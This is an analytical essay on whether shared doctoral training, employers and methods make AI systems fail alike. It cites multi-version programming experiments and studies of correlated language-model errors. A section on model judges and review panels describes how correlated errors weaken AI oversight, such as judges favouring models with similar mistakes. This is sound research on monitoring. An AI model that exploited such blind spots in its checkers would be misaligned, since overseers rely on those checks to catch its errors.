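Some of the professors who move to AI companies, such as economists, would never have supervised a doctorate in machine learning. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists between them in a few months. When the other professors move, the effect on the next cohort of doctoral students depends partly on whether they keep teaching. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep part-time university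 posts and continue training students before ChatGPT was released. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, according to 张. He regrets this, because professors who return can teach students what they learned at a company. But their return could also add to shared risk in a way that a permanent departure would not. A professor who spends two years at OpenAI and then goes back to Berkeley could pass OpenAI's habits to students who later join Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

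Professors' moves to companies could also leave students with fewer advisors to choose from. In the earlier example of a department with forty professors and 180 graduates in a decade, two randomly chosen graduates had about a 2% chance of sharing an advisor. If ten of the professors left and the other thirty took over their students, the chance would rise to about 2.8%. Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers account for the rise in moves from universities to companies, so universities may be losing people who would have started new groups.

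Earlier departures of professors did some measurable harm to students. Gofman and Jin (2021) found that students at affected universities went on to found fewer AI startups, mainly because of professors who had left before the students enrolled. Students who arrived in time to learn from the professor apparently gained something that online courses and free code did not replace. This supports the idea that advisors pass on more than their papers contain, although founding a startup is very different from sharing a blind spot.

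The 2026 departures will not affect frontier developers for some time, because a student who began a doctorate that autumn will probably finish in 2031 or 2032.

### The best case for each influence

John Schulman's path from Berkeley to OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines is a good test of the two views.

The best argument for treating doctoral training as the deeper influence is that it comes before moves between employers and its effects last through them. Schulman had one doctorate and three employers. If he learned at Berkeley how much evidence a new method needs, he could have brought that standard to all three companies. His moves would then explain how the standard spread, but Berkeley would be its source. An assessor who looked only at the moves might see the three companies agreeing and conclude that OpenAI had influenced the other two.

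The best argument for the influence of employers is that Schulman spent longer at OpenAI than most people spend on a doctorate, and worked on large language models there. Any knowledge of chatbot testing he brought to Anthropic more likely came from colleagues at OpenAI than from an advisor who worked on robots. Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, so they shared that link with him even though they had different advisors or none.

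For an ordinary researcher, the argument for employers is stronger than the argument for doctoral training, because far more pairs of researchers have shared an employer and what they learned there is closer to their work. The argument for doctoral training depends on a habit general enough to carry over from work on robots to work on chatbots, and on a person with enough authority to make a company adopt it. Nobody has yet documented such a case.

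### A study that could decide between them

A survey of how academic siblings and unrelated pairs judge ambiguous test results could also compare the two influences, if it recorded whether each pair had ever worked for the same employer at the same time. These invented results show how to read the answer:

| How often the two agree | Never shared an employer | Shared an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated researchers | 50% | 54% |
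| Academic siblings | 58% | 62% |

Here sharing an advisor adds 8 percentage points of agreement, and sharing an employer adds 4. If researchers who had shared both agreed 70% of the time, instead of the 62% expected from adding the two effects, the two influences would be reinforcing each other. The comparison should also separate researchers who studied under the same advisor at the same time from those who never met, since the agreement could come from friendship.

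Reliably detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 2,400 independent pairs of each kind, roughly six times as many as for a difference of 10 points. Frontier developers could probably supply enough unrelated pairs who had worked for the same company, but not nearly enough sibling pairs.

The professors who left in 2026 provide another way to separate the effects of training and selection, because some of their students will finish under a different advisor. Those students chose the same professor as earlier graduates did but received less of the professor's training. If they later agree with the earlier graduates as often as students who completed the whole doctorate under that professor do, the resemblance probably comes from selection; if they agree less often, the training probably matters. The researchers would need to know why each student changed advisor, because a professor who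 leaves for a company may take the most like-minded students along, much as Hinton took two of his to Google.

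## Judging whether shared training makes AI systems fail alike

Two researchers who had the same advisor might judge evidence the same way and still build AI systems that fail on different occasions. Testing this directly would require many teams with known backgrounds to build the same system, which would be far too expensive for frontier models. The closest controlled evidence comes from similar experiments with ordinary software.

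### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

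Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Knight and Leveson reported that shared mistakes were not confined to classmates, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. For example, all 71 failures of one Virginia program came on inputs where the same two Irvine programs also failed.

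But a fault found at both universities could still be more common among classmates. The paper lists joint failures only for pairs with one program from each university. Subtracting those from the total for all pairs gives the figure for classmates (an input on which three programs fail counts as three pairs):

| Pairs of programs | Number of pairs | Joint failures | Expected if independent | Ratio |
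|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same university | 189 | 2,777 | 69 | 40 |
| Different universities | 162 | 1,773 | 59 | 30 |

Relative to chance, classmates' programs failed together about a third more often than programs from different universities. This is only weak evidence of a university effect, because one pair of programs from different universities failed together 325 times, and about two more pairs like that among classmates would produce the whole gap. Programs written on opposite coasts failed together 30 times as often as chance predicts, which matters more than the difference between classmates and other pairs.

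The experiment also provides little evidence about doctoral groups, because the students shared a course rather than an advisor. Of the 26 who described their backgrounds, 14 were undergraduates and only four were working on doctorates.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of using several versions of critical software, rejected the result, as did three of his former students. They argued that the programming had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They believed a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

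Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although that experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs. The UCLA study that the critics cited as contrary evidence had found few identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting only identical faults can miss some of these shared failures.

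They cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, whose researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was one of those researchers. The reply gives only one side's account, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame the original finding on carelessness in two classes.

### Why people who never met make the same mistakes

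Four of the 27 students mistakenly compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Experience did little to prevent such failures. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with none.

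Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put into a formula the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone. Write θ for the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

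The variance is the excess over independence, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average θ for A × average θ for B) + covariance of the two

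The covariance is large if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

For example, suppose 98% of inputs never cause a failure, 1% involve awkward geometry and 1% involve rounding. Programs written by method A fail on 80% of the geometry inputs and 20% of the rounding inputs. Programs written by method B do the reverse. Every program fails on 1% of all inputs.

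| Pair | Both fail on geometry | Both fail on rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use method A | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.0068 |
| One uses A, the other B | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| Independent failures | | | 0.0001 |

Mixing the methods cuts joint failures by more than half, but they are still 32 times as common as they would be if failures were independent. If A never failed on rounding and B never failed on geometry, joint failures would disappear.

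Likewise, hiring from a second doctoral group makes joint failures rarer only if its graduates struggle with different problems than the first group's graduates do. This is true even if the two groups' advisors never met.

Some problems may seem inherently hard because nobody in the field was taught how to solve them. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake with cosines to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, which a different curriculum might have corrected. Recruiting from more universities would not fix such gaps if they all teach much the same thing.

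### How often AI models share mistakes

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models often chose the same wrong option on legal questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on a much larger scale, with answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
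|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Unrelated students taking the same exam would also agree more often than random guessers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that takes accuracy into account:

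similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would choose the same option 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 ≈ 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to each option.

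Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for this trend.

They also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A developer that checks its model with a rival's could therefore get too favorable a result if the two models make similar mistakes.

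Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Kohli also tested Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, using disagreement among 100 human annotators to measure difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Grouping the items more finely by difficulty raised this to 13.5%. But the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models, so the test could underestimate the role of difficulty.

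Some mistakes seem common to every model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. An assessor should read these problems before looking for a cause, because a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

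How alike two models seem also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. If researchers' shared training made developers' systems alike in general, its effect should persist across tasks, but it could still make them alike on only some kinds of task.

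### Which shared factors predict joint errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested which features of two models predict that they will give the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and coming from the same company added 6.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

Later studies also found modest differences between models of the same family and models of different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) bases its figures on probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify whether it treats a statement as true.

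| Error correlation | Same family or provider | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

These differences are useful evidence about the effect of shared staff. Two models from one company usually share many researchers, as well as data, code and tests. If all of that adds only 2 to 7 points of agreement, a few researchers at two rival companies who had the same doctoral adviser probably add much less.

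This argument could go wrong in two ways. A habit common to every developer would raise agreement within and between companies equally, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The comparison also covers test questions, whereas researchers' shared training might matter more for decisions about which safety tests to run.

None of these studies records where the people who built the models did their doctorates. An analyst could add this information to the existing data, calculate the overlap probability for each pair of developers by university and by advisor, and check whether it predicts shared errors. The analysis would also have to account for past employers and any known sharing of data. The main obstacle is the small number of developers. Ten developers make only 45 pairs, however many models each releases, and almost none of those pairs would have a measurable overlap in advisors.

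### Rival explanations

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the texts that 38 models from 20 providers wrote in response to the same prompts. They measured similarity with a compression program, which stores two texts in less space if they share patterns. Pairs of models whose texts shared more patterns gave the same wrong answers somewhat more often on ten unrelated tests. They suspect that the models are alike because of similar training data, architectures and development pipelines, and perhaps because some models learned from others' outputs, but they did not test these causes separately.

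Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture alone may not be enough to make models more varied. They also found that similarity rose with accuracy more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. Developers adjust those models to satisfy users and often to score well on public benchmarks, so similar goals could lead to similar mistakes whoever does the work.

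Commercial incentives can also change how researchers work. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied AI papers published with code and found that teams mixing academics and company researchers were closer to industry in the questions they chose and how they worked. Companies may have picked academics who already worked this way. But if employers cause the difference, they could make researchers from different doctoral groups more alike.

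AI models themselves may now also bring shared habits into research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Suppose a rival's models also led 26% of its research. If an assessor picked one piece of work from each company at random, models would have led both pieces about 6.8% of the time (0.26 × 0.26). If the models' judgements had a correlation of 0.26, the lowest figure in the table above, they would contribute an average of 0.068 × 0.26, or about 0.018. That is about seven times the 0.0025 that shared advisors contributed in the earlier comparison with past employers. Correlations on test questions may not apply to research decisions, and people still supervise the work, but the models that companies use for research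 could soon be a larger common influence than the doctorates of the companies' researchers.

An assessor can separate these causes only by changing one at a time, which is affordable with small models:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Training data | Train models with the same code on separate data |
| Architecture | Train different architectures on the same data |
| Copied outputs | Compare a model's errors before and after it learns from a rival's answers |
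| Benchmarks | Compare errors on familiar tests with errors on new kinds of task |
| Commercial incentives | Compare companies' models with those of non-commercial groups |
| AI-led research | Give the same research problem to people and to models |
| Doctoral training | Give the same data and tools to teams from one doctoral group and from several |

The last test would come closest to repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment for AI. If models built by teams from one research group shared no more errors than models built by teams from several groups, doctoral training would be an unlikely cause of the errors that frontier models share.

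### Disagreement within one lineage

People often cite Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as evidence that a shared intellectual background does not produce shared beliefs. LeCun was Hinton's postdoc, Bengio and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it and has publicly dismissed such fears.

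The disagreement among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun rules out the idea that close academic ties settle what people believe about AI risk, but it is weak evidence against a smaller influence. Suppose two people with such ties agree on a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, compared with 50% for strangers. A group of three would then be split 60% of the time, compared with 75% for three strangers, so one split group barely distinguishes the two cases. The three researchers also had different doctoral advisors, so their disagreement doesn't show whether students of the same advisor tend to agree.

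People also tend to notice when they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have had to defend their answers in public for years. They all backed neural networks when most of the field did not, so they may share technical assumptions even though they disagree about risk. A shared blind spot is more likely to involve something nobody asks them about, such as how many times to repeat an experiment.

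### Reviewers from other groups

The easiest remedy is to have people from different doctoral groups check important decisions. A large developer probably employs such people already, so the checks would mainly take up their time and cause some delay. Bringing in outsiders is harder, because the company has to pay them and risk revealing its methods.

Background alone is a poor way to choose a reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false statement. If each accepts a fraction p of false statements and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

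p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false statements (p) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false statements. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering p to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A more careful reviewer from the same group can therefore be more useful than a less careful one from elsewhere. In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

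A developer could test whether outside reviewers help by planting known faults in test reports or training code. Suppose the usual reviewer misses 20 of 100 faults. A second reviewer from the same doctoral group also misses 20, including 12 that the first reviewer missed. A reviewer from another group misses 25, but only eight of those are faults the first reviewer missed. The outside reviewer is less accurate, yet catches 12 of the first reviewer's 20 misses, while the second reviewer from the same group catches eight.

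With only 100 faults, this difference could easily be luck. Reliably telling 12% from 8% would take nearly 900 planted faults for each kind of reviewer if the two kinds checked separate sets, or fewer if both checked the same ones. The developer would also need several reviewers of each kind, because one person may be unusually good.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller's result suggests requiring different methods as well as different people. One team could test a model by asking it questions, while another examined its internal activity. In principle, this would help even if everyone on both teams had the same advisor.

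The usual objection to writing several independent versions of a program is cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. A second frontier model would still be extremely expensive, so this remedy is better suited to testing and monitoring software than to the model itself.

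Different programs written by language models may have the same faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that such programs often seemed to fail in different ways when the underlying fault was the same. In one case, four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions with a particular fault. Counting the different failure patterns would have made those programs look more varied than they were.

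A different method doesn't guarantee different errors either. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with models' written answers and found that pairs of probes accepted the same false statement 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the written answers.

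A detailed task description can also make separate teams' work alike. Knight and Leveson criticized one UCLA experiment because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, leaving the programs little room to differ. A developer that wants an independent safety test should tell the second team what the test has to establish and let them choose the method.

The fairest measure of success compares the number of joint failures with the number for two equally accurate teams that used the same method. When the right answers are unknown, Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check gives a minimum number of joint failures. It presents each checker with a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two checkers both accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both accept only the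 false statement, so a low count does not show that their errors are independent.

### Support for new doctoral groups

A funder could try to broaden where researchers train, but this would be slow. At the median rate of 0.45 doctorates per professor a year, ten new professors would produce about 4.5 graduates annually, equivalent to 0.17% of the American computing doctorates awarded in 2024. If each student cost $100,000 a year for five and a half years, the students alone would cost about $2.5 million a year. The first would graduate five or six years after the program began, and only some would join frontier developers.

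New groups may also repeat what older ones teach. Half of computing professors in one large dataset trained at 18 departments, so a new professor will often come from a well-established group. A funder who wants different habits should ask applicants how they decide that a result is convincing, and favor those whose answers differ for good reasons. Choosing people only for attending an unusual university could mean paying for weaker training without gaining independence.

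The overlap probability would show whether developers had begun to hire from a wider range of groups, but not whether their systems had become less likely to fail together. A funder could get an earlier indication by giving students the planted-fault test at the start and end of their doctorates. If graduates of the new groups catch faults that graduates of established groups miss, and the two did not differ in this way at the start, the new groups are probably teaching something different. If both sets of graduates miss the same faults, the money would do more good elsewhere.
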